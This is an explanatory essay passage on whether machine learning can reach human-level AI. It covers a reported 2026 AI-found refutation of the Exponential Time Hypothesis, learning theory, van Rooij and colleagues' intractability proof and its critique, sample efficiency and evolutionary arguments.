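Arguments from hardness also depend on assumptions, and in October 2026 AI systems refuted one of the most widely used. 3-SAT can be solved faster than by trying every setting. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, cites a 1985 method that takes about 1.618^n steps. For 100 switches, that cuts the 40,000 years in the table to about 13 minutes. Later methods lowered the base further, but each still had a fixed base above 1.

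In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that there is a constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. A stronger version, SETH, holds that as the number of variables per clause grows, the best achievable exponent approaches n, the exponent for trying every assignment.

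On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes both hypotheses. Its running time is 2 raised to a constant multiple of n × log log n / √log n. The factor log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass soon simplified the argument in an 18-page proof. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that they developed it with extensive help from ChatGPT.

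Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains where the square root comes from. Anthropic's algorithm counts the solutions by converting them into one huge sum over a network of K points, each linked to every other. It rewrites that sum as a combination of sums that take less computation, merges groups of points and repeats. Each level squares the number of points the algorithm can handle, which doubles log K, and multiplies the exponent by about 1/√2. The exponent therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√log K, so halving it requires raising K to the fourth power.

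The refutation undermines a large body of work. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) gives Anthropic's count of more than 800 papers that assume ETH or something stronger. A typical result had the form "if ETH is true, this problem takes at least this long". One such problem was to find k people who all know one another in a group of n. Checking every set of k people takes about n^k steps, and under ETH no method could do much better. Other researchers showed that, if SETH is true, no method can find the fewest edits needed to turn one long text into another much faster than the standard method, which takes time proportional to the square of the texts' length.

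Those limits may still hold, but they are no longer supported. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several problems that did become easier because of the faster algorithm, including the host's problem of leaving people out so that no enemies remain.

### What the refutation did not change

P versus NP is still open, since the new running time for 3-SAT is far above any fixed power of n. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, adds that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem or for Subset Sum, the problem of choosing some of n numbers to reach a given total. The best methods still take roughly 2^n steps for the travelling salesman problem and 2^(n/2) for Subset Sum. Both problems can be translated into 3-SAT, but the translation needs too many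 variables for the new result to help.

In a related case, an extra factor of log n in the number of switches is enough to lose the gain. If the solution to a problem has to form one connected network, a natural translation uses about n log n switches for n points. The exponent in the new running time is then about n × √log n × log log n, which is larger than n.

Most of the old limits also survive in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are consistent with this because dividing n by √log n reduces it by less than raising it to any such power would. Finding a route that visits every point of a flat network once needed an exponent of about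 √n under ETH, and under the older hypothesis the exponent still cannot be n^0.49. The paper also discusses weaker hypotheses to fall back on if this one fails.

### The size at which the new algorithms win

The real constants are much worse than 1, but even with a hidden constant of 1, the new formula would help little at ordinary sizes. For a million switches, log log n / √log n is about 0.97, so the exponent would fall by only 3 per cent, whereas the 1985 method already cuts it by about 31 per cent.

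In the news report *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Voss (2026) writes that Anthropic's algorithm beats trying every setting at more than 10^10000 variables, or switches. According to Majdoddin, Anthropic remarked that its bound wins only when log m is above 8,000, where m is the number of conditions. With logarithms to base 2, that means more than 2^8000 conditions, or about 10^2400. Voss's figure is closer to the one Majdoddin calculates for lists with one condition per switch, which is 2^33858, or about 10^10200.

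Neither number applies to harder lists. With five conditions per switch, the crossover is at 2^275616 conditions. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin estimates that the crossover with the best earlier methods is at 2^(2.2 × 10^12) switches, a number with about 660 billion digits. OpenAI's algorithm is no more practical, since Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of its two versions tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131071 switches or conditions.

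Better engineering would not close the gap. Majdoddin lowered the crossover for the easiest lists to 2^420 conditions (about 10^126), still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He also derived a lower bound of about 2^6000 switches for general 3-SAT, which applies to every algorithm that uses the same kind of recursion as Anthropic's.

Finding a program usually takes more computation than running it, as with a trained language model, but here the reverse is true. Claude found the algorithm by writing 14 million tokens, or word fragments, while a problem big enough to benefit from it would not fit in the universe.

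### How firm an assumed limit is

Two other assumptions were disproved in the same month. Researchers had thought that deciding whether any three of n whole numbers add up to zero, a problem called 3SUM, would always take about n² steps, and that finding the shortest route between every pair of n places would always take about n³. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces notes that the computer scientist Bill Gasarch wrote two years earlier on why people believed all three assumptions. His main reason was that many people had looked for faster methods and failed, which he admitted was not mathematical evidence.

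Another reason Gasarch believed that P and NP differ is that a tractable method for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. This makes an argument against AI from NP-hardness stronger than one from ETH would have been, though it still assumes that P and NP differ. The failure to find a tractable method is also weaker evidence than it was, because AI systems can now search for algorithms that people missed.

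The three results would not make any AI cheaper to train or run. The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for shortest routes. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1.6 per cent smaller than n², ignoring constant factors. Gasarch suggests that researchers could now assume 3SUM takes at least about n^1.5 steps, until AI finds a faster algorithm than that.

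## What a network can represent and what it can learn

A program with human-level abilities may exist and need little compute to run, but developers still have to find it, and they currently search by training neural networks. A network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on examples. The search can fail because no setting of the weights gives the network human-level abilities, or because training never reaches a setting that does.

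In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts objections to language models by whether they concern what a network can represent or what it can learn, and finds that a surprising number are about learning. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, argues that intelligence requires an internal model of the world. Judea Pearl, who developed the modern theory of causal reasoning, argues that it requires the ability to reason about interventions. Neither has shown that a network's weights could not be set to provide these abilities.

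### Representing a function

Some models have limits that no amount of training could remove. An n-gram model predicts each word from the few words before it. If it uses only the previous three words, it cannot add two long numbers, because they are no longer in its input as it writes the answer. Guerzhoy reads "stochastic parrots", a famous criticism of language models, as a claim that they resemble n-gram models.

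In theory, neural networks do not have this kind of limit. The universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and others proved from 1989 onwards, shows that for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error above zero, some network with a single layer of units between its input and output matches the function to within that margin on every input in the range. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed curve to the total, and almost any curve except a polynomial will do.

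A network can approximate a curve with steps, because a single unit can act as a step that switches on at a chosen input. For inputs from 0 to 1, about fifty units can follow any curve to within 0.01, provided its slope stays between -1 and 1. With ten inputs, the same construction needs a grid of 50^10 boxes, or about 10^17. The universal approximation theorem sets no limit on the number of units, so it covers networks that, like Aaronson's lookup table of conversations, are too large to build.

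Language models use a design called the transformer, which writes its output one token at a time. For each token, it can look back over its context window, the text it has read and written so far. In 2019 Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló proved that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that for every Turing machine, some setting of the weights makes a transformer imitate it. In their proof, each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. To find the symbol under the head, the network adds up the moves to get the head's position, then looks back to the last time the head was there. The proof assumes an unlimited number of steps and unlimited precision in the network's internal numbers.

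Researchers have since made these conditions more realistic. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer with modest precision can solve only a narrow class of problems if it has to answer at once, but can solve every problem in P if it first writes out a number of intermediate steps that grows polynomially with the length of the input. In 2025 Qian Li and Yuyi Wang proved that a transformer of fixed size and fixed precision can simulate any Turing machine if its context window is long enough. A window of s tokens gives it roughly the power of a Turing machine with s squares of tape. Ruizhong Qiu and colleagues proved that one fixed transformer can compute every computable function when given a suitable prompt.

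These are all existence proofs, in which mathematicians chose the weights. Landgrebe and Smith are right that such theorems do not show that training will find those weights.

### A simple rule that training misses

Suppose a panel has 100 switches and a light, and the light is on when an odd number of the switches in some secret group are up. A network with about 100 units can compute this rule, whichever switches are in the group. But training works by following small improvements, and here there are none to follow, because even a guess that gets the whole group right except for one switch predicts the light correctly exactly half the time, the same as tossing a coin.

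The forum post *The subset parity learning problem* compares this to searching with a box that displays "warmer" or "colder" after each guess. The box gives a reliable answer about once in 10^30 guesses and a random one the rest of the time.

A different method solves the puzzle easily. Each observation of the switches and the light gives an equation, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, about which switches are in the group. Slightly more than 100 observations are enough to solve the equations by elimination, as in school algebra. If the light is wrong one time in ten, elimination fails, and nobody knows a fast method that works.

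### Learning from examples

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined what is now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which allows for small errors and bad luck. A learner receives random examples of a hidden rule from a known class of rules. In a reasonable amount of time and with high probability, it has to produce a rule that is right about most new examples from the same source. But it has to succeed for every rule in the class and every source of examples, as Hirahara and Nanashima explain in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*.

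Suppose the class contains |H| rules, one of which is exactly right, and the learner picks any rule that fits all the examples so far. To have an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to see m examples, where

m = (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

The proof is short. A rule that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits all m with probability below e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is below |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

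The panel has 2^100 possible groups of switches, so with ε and δ both at 1 per cent, the formula gives about 7,400 examples. For all programs of up to 1,000 binary digits it gives only about 70,000, because m depends on the logarithm of the number of rules. For programs as large as LLaMa-3.1-405B, it gives about 4.5 × 10^14, roughly thirty times the number of tokens Meta trained that model on. These numbers are always enough, but a learner may need far fewer, as with the switches, where a hundred or so equations are enough.

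Computation is often a bigger obstacle than the number of examples. Seventy thousand examples are enough to pick out a good 1,000-bit program, but trying every program of that length would take about 10^301 attempts. The formula also gives no guarantee if the future differs from the past, which is why Landgrebe and Smith reject it for human affairs.

### No free lunch

PAC learning starts from a limited class of rules. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, cover learning without such a limit.

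A panel with three switches has eight possible settings. If any rule could control the panel's light, there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. After a learner has seen the light for five of the settings, eight rules still fit, one for each combination of on and off in the remaining three settings. Whatever the learner predicts for an unseen setting, four of the eight rules agree and four disagree. Averaged over all the rules, every learner therefore scores 50 per cent on unseen settings, even one that looks for patterns and then predicts the opposite.

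In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet cited the theorem as proof that there is no such thing as "general" intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He argued that real environments share much of their structure. Human brains still work on the Moon, where none of our ancestors lived, because learning from past experience works there too. People would do badly in a universe where the future had no describable relation to the past, but AI forecasts don't need to cover such a universe. The lecture notes *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* likewise list the impossibility of AGI among the conclusions people wrongly draw from the theorem.

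*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) draws the more careful conclusion from such results that calling a system generally intelligent has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each one comes up and the resources available. People are not general in any absolute sense either, since they also do well on some tasks and badly on others. Two forecasters with different lists of tasks are therefore predicting different events, even if both call the event AGI.

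A learner does better than chance by having an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some of the rules that fit the examples over others. Image-recognition networks, for instance, often slide small detectors across the whole picture. A detector covering 5 by 5 pixels in three colours has 75 weights, and what it learns about edges in one corner applies everywhere. A unit connected to every pixel of a 224-by-224 colour picture would have about 150,000 weights and would have to learn about each corner separately. The sliding detector's bias suits photographs because objects look much the same wherever they appear.

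Transformers seem to have a bias that suits human language, although nobody designed it. Noam Chomsky and two co-authors claimed in 2023 that language models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in 2024 by training small models on English and on artificial variants of it. Some variants had scrambled word order, and others had grammatical rules that depended on counting words. The models learned English better than the variants.

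### The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) attempts to prove, using learning theory, that machine learning cannot find a program with human abilities in any realistic time. The paper accepts that such a program exists, because it accepts that thinking is a form of computation.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw examples that each pair a situation, written as n binary digits, with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, even one that nobody has invented yet. The task, AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A of at most K binary digits that satisfies

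Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a random situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the score for choosing at random. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If people might do any of 10 things out of a possible 1,000, random choice scores 1 per cent, and a program that scored 2 per cent would pass. Ingenia also does not have to succeed every time.

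The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw examples, each a string x of n binary digits with a label y of 0 or 1. One of two cases is guaranteed to hold, and the solver must decide which. In the perfect case, some fast program of at most k digits gets every label right. In the chance case, every program of that size is at best barely better than a coin toss, right at most 1/2 + 2^(−n^(1−δ)) of the time for some constant δ between 0 and 1. Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) proves that deciding between the two cases is NP-hard.

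Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method that solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle. Treat each x as a situation and each y as what a person did in it, and set K equal to k.
3. Run the method many times, and test every program it produces on fresh examples.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

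In the perfect case a good program exists, so the method will eventually produce one that does better than chance. In the chance case no such program exists. Ingenia's method would therefore distinguish the two cases quickly, which is an NP-hard problem. Most complexity theorists think a quick solution is impossible, even for methods that use random sampling and occasionally make mistakes.

That belief is an unproven assumption, slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. According to a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, researchers have no viable approach to settling P versus NP. The faster 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 do not threaten the assumption.

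The paper also claims that learning at human scale would take an "astronomical" amount of resources, but the assumption rules out only polynomial methods. A method taking n^(log log n) steps is not polynomial, yet for n = 1,000 it would take only about 10^10 steps, which a modern chip does in a fraction of a second. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have excluded such methods for 3-SAT. Without it, excluding them requires something like the Satisfiability Hypothesis.

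Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any AI system people build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which may look human but will be wrong in exponentially many situations and will fail rigorous tests. They extend this conclusion to separate abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They also argue against the claim that AGI is inevitable, which they say would require a proof that some practical procedure is bound to find AGI.

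### What the proof leaves out

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof goes wrong when it relabels the puzzle's strings as human situations and behaviour. Ingenia only needs a method that learns from human behaviour, but the proof requires one that learns from whatever source of examples a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle supplies. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the puzzles, and then there would be no contradiction. The argument does prove that no fast method can learn from every source, but theorists have known roughly that since Valiant's work in 1984.

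Human behaviour is far from an arbitrary source of data. Chess players make legal moves, and people mostly write grammatical sentences. The gap in the proof resembles concluding that a particular formula is hard to solve because 3-SAT is NP-hard, which does not follow.

Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out things that machines have already learned to do. Its mathematics refers to people only in the names of the variables, so one could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people have sorted into categories. The same steps would then prove that no machine can feasibly learn to classify ImageNet. But in 2012 a network learned to sort such photographs into 1,000 categories, choosing the right one about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures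 from bright ones, which one line of code can do.

Van Rooij and colleagues' result does not bound the difficulty of the real task in either direction. They call it a lower bound because real engineers have worse data than Ingenia, but Ingenia's task is harder than the real one in that it requires success on every source.

Another gap concerns the size limit K. In the perfect case of Hirahara's construction, the rule behind the labels is always of the same kind as the panel of switches, with y depending on whether an odd number of certain digits in x are 1. Hirahara points out that finding a rule that fits is easy by elimination. The NP-hard problem is deciding whether a much shorter program would also work. A rule of this kind takes only about n digits to write down, so an engineer with room for a program slightly longer than the description of one situation could learn any of them. The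 hard cases in the proof are therefore ones where the program has to be shorter than that description. Developers use programs that are far longer. LLaMa-3.1-405B takes up 6.5 × 10^12 binary digits, while the longest text it can read at once takes up about two million.

One could remove this restriction by assuming that certain codes are unbreakable, since cryptographers try to design functions whose outputs nobody can learn to predict. Without the restriction, the theorem would still be about arbitrary sources.

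The paper's standard for success is also hard to reconcile with Van Rooij and colleagues' view that existing systems fail it. A 1,000-character reply to a typed message, using only letters and spaces, could be any of 27^1000 strings. On Shannon's estimate, about 2^1000 of these are plausible English, so a random string is plausible about once in 10^1130 tries. A chatbot that gave a suitable reply one time in a hundred would pass easily, and today's chatbots do much better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their condition concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, but then the theorem does not rule out human-like performance on situations of the size people face.

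### Could someone repair the proof?

A sound version of the proof would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. Guerzhoy considers avoiding this problem by finding some part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. For example, a person with pen and paper could compute a hash, a cryptographic scrambling of a message, and no known learner could predict the result from the message alone. But the task might become much easier if the examples included the person's working, and if the training data contained code for the procedure, a learner could run it. Few employers need a machine that learns hash functions from human examples anyway, because ordinary programs already compute them.

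Inductive bias is a further obstacle to proving the theorem, which has to cover every possible method, including those that start out well suited to human behaviour. At the extreme, a method could contain the finished program and just print it out. In complexity theory, that would count as a fast solution for the one source that matters, and van Rooij and colleagues grant that such a program exists. The method would be useless to Ingenia, who does not have the program, but complexity theory is about families of problems and cannot express that difficulty. Children are a more realistic example. They come to behave like people after a couple of decades of experience, starting from a brain that evolution shaped for the purpose. If a computer could feasibly simulate a newborn's brain, a feasible way of learning human behaviour would exist, though engineers might never find it.

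Guerzhoy (2026) makes a similar argument from evolution. If producing creatures with human language were intractable for any physical process, he argues, then either P equals NP or life on Earth was exponentially lucky. He thinks the first is easier to believe. But evolution had billions of years and did not learn from examples of human behaviour, so its success is weak evidence about what a company can do in ten years.

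In 2025 Hirahara and Nanashima characterised, without unproven assumptions, which sources a fast method can learn from, in terms of how well a program can compress the data piece by piece as it arrives. Human text compresses very well. In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the language model Chinchilla to shrink a billion characters of Wikipedia to about 8 per cent of their original size, against about 32 per cent for the common program gzip. The comparison favours Chinchilla, because it leaves out the model's weights, which take up far more space than the text, and because the model had probably seen much of Wikipedia during training.

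In 2026, the journal that had published the theorem, *Computational Brain & Behavior*, published a later version of Guerzhoy's critique. Van Rooij and Guest do not appear to have published a direct reply, and they still describe AI systems as decoys in their 2026 article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*.

Guerzhoy accepts that people may never discover a good enough inductive bias for training an AGI, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable. The lack of proof is a fair objection to anyone who is certain that AGI will arrive, but a much weaker one to a forecaster who gives AGI a 60 per cent chance by some date.

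## Data, learning efficiency and the cost of evolution

Children learn to talk, reason and work from a couple of decades of experience, and Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing speed, 10^15 FLOP/s, doesn't explain how. A chip that matched that speed could still need far more examples than a child to learn the same thing. On text, today's models are far less sample-efficient than children, meaning they improve far less from each unit of data.

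### Words and tokens

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares a 13-year-old, who may have encountered about 100 million words, with Llama 3, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so Llama 3's training data contained roughly 110,000 times as many words. The paper describes the gap as three to four orders of magnitude, but its figures give five.

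At the same rate, a 20-year-old would have encountered about 150 million words, and reading for an hour a day as a teenager would bring the total to nearly 200 million. Someone reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need about 86,000 years to read Llama 3's training text. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish how much text they used to train their current models, but the Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025.

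A child learns from far fewer words than a model but uses much more computation per word. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain does about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 20 years, or 3 × 10^15 per word if a person encounters 200 million words in that time. Training Llama-3 70B took less than 10^12 FLOP per word. The brain's figure is over 3,000 times higher, although most of its computation is for things other than language, such as seeing and moving.

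Yann LeCun argued in 2024 that counting words leaves out most of the data a child learns from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun estimated that the two optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, which adds up to about 10^15 bytes by age four. Llama 3's training text comes to about 6 × 10^13 bytes, so by this count the child has received nearly twenty times as much data.

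LeCun's rate is probably too high. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from recordings of guinea pig retinas that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second. For two eyes, that gives about 1.4 × 10^14 bytes by the age of four, just over twice Llama 3's total. Much of this data is also repetitive, since a second glance at the same wall adds almost nothing. Children born blind get none of it but learn to speak at close to the usual ages, so vision can't explain the whole gap, though these children still have touch, sound and people who respond to them.

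### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge, held yearly since 2023, is a competition to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters. In the 2025 round, the main track allowed at most 100 million words and a smaller track 10 million, and teams could go through the text only about ten times (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules do not restrict FLOP, so teams could try to make up for missing data with more computation.

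The organisers supplied a collection of 100 million words, but teams could use their own text instead. The collection contained about 29 million words of transcribed speech around children, 26 million of children's stories, 20 million of film subtitles, 15 million of Wikipedia in simple English and 9 million of adult conversation.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs by the gate bark" and "the dogs by the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the best models from several years. The best score is 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. An individual person scores about 90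 per cent.

Some of the 2025 entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which Meta had trained on trillions of tokens. Most of that text was therefore unnecessary for learning basic grammar. But on GLUE, a set of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the small models did worse than both the Llama model and people.

The models also did badly on rarer grammar. One model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent on constructions that linguists use to argue that children are born with knowledge of grammar. On turning statements into questions, models trained on up to 100 million words barely beat guessing. Bazin and colleagues conclude that consistently high scores still require "inhuman amounts of data". They add that the models already have an advantage because they go through the text ten times, while a child hears each sentence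 once.

The competition has not produced steady progress. In the 2025 main track, no entry beat the previous year's winner, which the organisers had retrained under the new rules. It averaged 43.5 across the tests, and the best new entry averaged 36.6. In the 10-million-word track, the best entries beat it by 42.3 to 37.4. Many teams tried presenting the text in order of difficulty, but changes to the network or to what it had to predict worked better. In the text-only tracks, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between a model's training FLOP and its score, so at this scale more computation has not yet made up for less data.

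*Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of videos of individual children aged 6 to 36 months. The models' grammar improved reasonably well with more data, but their understanding of meaning and of the world improved less than in models trained on artificial text. Children may learn these partly by looking and touching. The 2025 BabyLM challenge had a track for models that learn from images as well as words, but its only entry did worse than the organisers' own models, and the organisers suspect that the image data they supplied held teams back. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a track for the 2026 round that adds Dutch and Chinese to English.

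### How much text is left

If models need this much text, developers could run out. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for repetition and poor quality. Their 90 per cent range runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032 if datasets kept growing at the same rate.

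Alibaba's 36 trillion tokens are about an eighth of the central estimate. Developers usually get the best results by enlarging the network and the text in proportion, which makes training compute grow with the square of the text. Eight times more text would therefore support about 64 times more compute, an increase that would take less than three years at the recent fivefold annual growth.

Developers have partly escaped this limit by using computation to produce data. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. AlphaGo Zero was a very inefficient learner, but this didn't matter because a computer can play Go quickly and determine the winner.

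This method is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied it to a language model, using mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent during training, without any worked solutions from people. A computer can also check proofs written in Lean, so they can provide the same kind of feedback.

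Developers also train on synthetic data, which are examples generated by a program or another model. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) learned from 100 million artificial geometry theorems and proofs and solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems. Synthetic text is riskier when nothing checks it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each generation of models trains only on the previous generation's output, rare kinds of text disappear and quality collapses. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that quality does not collapse if developers keep the original human data in the mix.

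### Does inefficiency cost money or time?

Where a computer can generate and check practice with little compute, low sample efficiency only increases the training compute needed, which is R in the formula for the wait. If a learner needs ten times as much practice as it should, this still adds about 1.4 years to the wait when compute grows fivefold a year, and 2.5 years when it grows 2.5-fold.

Other skills depend on feedback that nobody can speed up. Suppose an AI could learn to judge drug candidates only from the outcomes of 1,000 successful development programmes. American regulators approve about fifty new drugs a year, so collecting those outcomes would take about twenty years, however many chips the developer had. Records of past drugs would shorten the wait, and good simulations could remove it. Learning to run a company or negotiate a treaty poses the same problem, with fewer records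 and worse simulations.

A trained model may also be a much better learner than the process that trained it. In 2024 Google's researchers put a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, into Gemini 1.5's prompt. With no change to its weights, the model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Small models mostly lack this skill. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits behind it form only after a network has trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly two to four times what the BabyLM rules allow even when repeated text is counted. Inefficient training on trillions of tokens can therefore produce a model that learns some new things from a few hundred pages, though it loses what it has learned when the text leaves its context window.

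The human brain may have become an efficient learner in a similar way, with evolution as the slow and wasteful outer process. If so, comparing a training run with one childhood is unfair, because the training run also has to do some of the work that evolution did.

### If evolution did it, can engineers?

Hans Moravec compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flying was possible before people managed it, and brains show the same for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the reasoning in steps, here slightly reworded:

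1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. So it is not extremely hard for evolution to produce human intelligence.
3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

The third step needs a reason to think that engineers search better than evolution does. Engineers have some advantages, since evolution has no foresight, was not directed at intelligence, and involved much selection for other things, such as success in the contest between parasites and immune systems. But as Shulman and Bostrom note, the evolutionary argument provides no evidence for optimism about engineers, so that optimism needs separate support.

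In another version of the argument, engineers would run artificial evolution on computers fast enough to repeat what natural selection did, without needing any insight. This version depends on how much computation evolution used.

### We would see success either way

Both versions rely on the second step, which doesn't follow from the first. Suppose that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Anyone who asks how hard it was must live on a planet where it happened, so they would find that evolution had succeeded no matter how unlikely that was (an observation selection effect).

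Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. God creates ten people if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and puts them in numbered rooms. Someone finds that they are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, they should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who exists. Their chance of being in the first ten rooms was 100 per cent after heads and 1 per cent after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, existing at all is also evidence for the outcome with more people. That favours tails by 100 to 1, which cancels the evidence from the room number, so the probability of heads is one-half.

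On the self-indication assumption, the second step is almost certainly true. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so our existence is overwhelming evidence that it does. But the same reasoning makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, if that had any prior chance of being true. Many people think our existence alone can't justify that conclusion.

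The self-sampling assumption gives no such boost, so its supporters have to look at evolutionary history in detail. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever independently of our ancestors. The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence appeared in our line, so these other cases are evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a clever animal without extraordinary luck.

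The evidence has two gaps. All these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, so the evolution of neurons might have been a fluke. No other species has reached human-level intelligence, so that last step might also have been a fluke, although Shulman and Bostrom point out that the first species to reach it may prevent others from doing so.

The timing of human evolution is evidence about how much luck its last stage needed. A step is "hard" if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson showed that on the rare planets where every hard step succeeds in time, the steps are spread roughly evenly over the habitable period, however much they differ in difficulty. In Hanson's model, Earth stays habitable for about 5.5 billion years, and people appeared with about 1.1 billion left. If there were seven hard steps, only 0.8^7, or 21 per cent,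 of such planets would finish as early as Earth did. With hundreds of hard steps, the chance would be practically zero. The model also implies that at most one hard step has happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

### Counting evolution's computation

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would need to be to rerun a billion years of evolution in one year. They assumed that 10^25 neurons are alive at any time, mostly in insects and other small creatures. Simulating one neuron takes between about 1 and 10^10 FLOP/s, depending on the detail. They gave a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, though their own inputs imply a low end of 10^34. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 ran at 10^16 FLOP/s. They thought an efficient search could reduce the requirement by many orders of magnitude, but could not tell whether by 5, 10 or 25.

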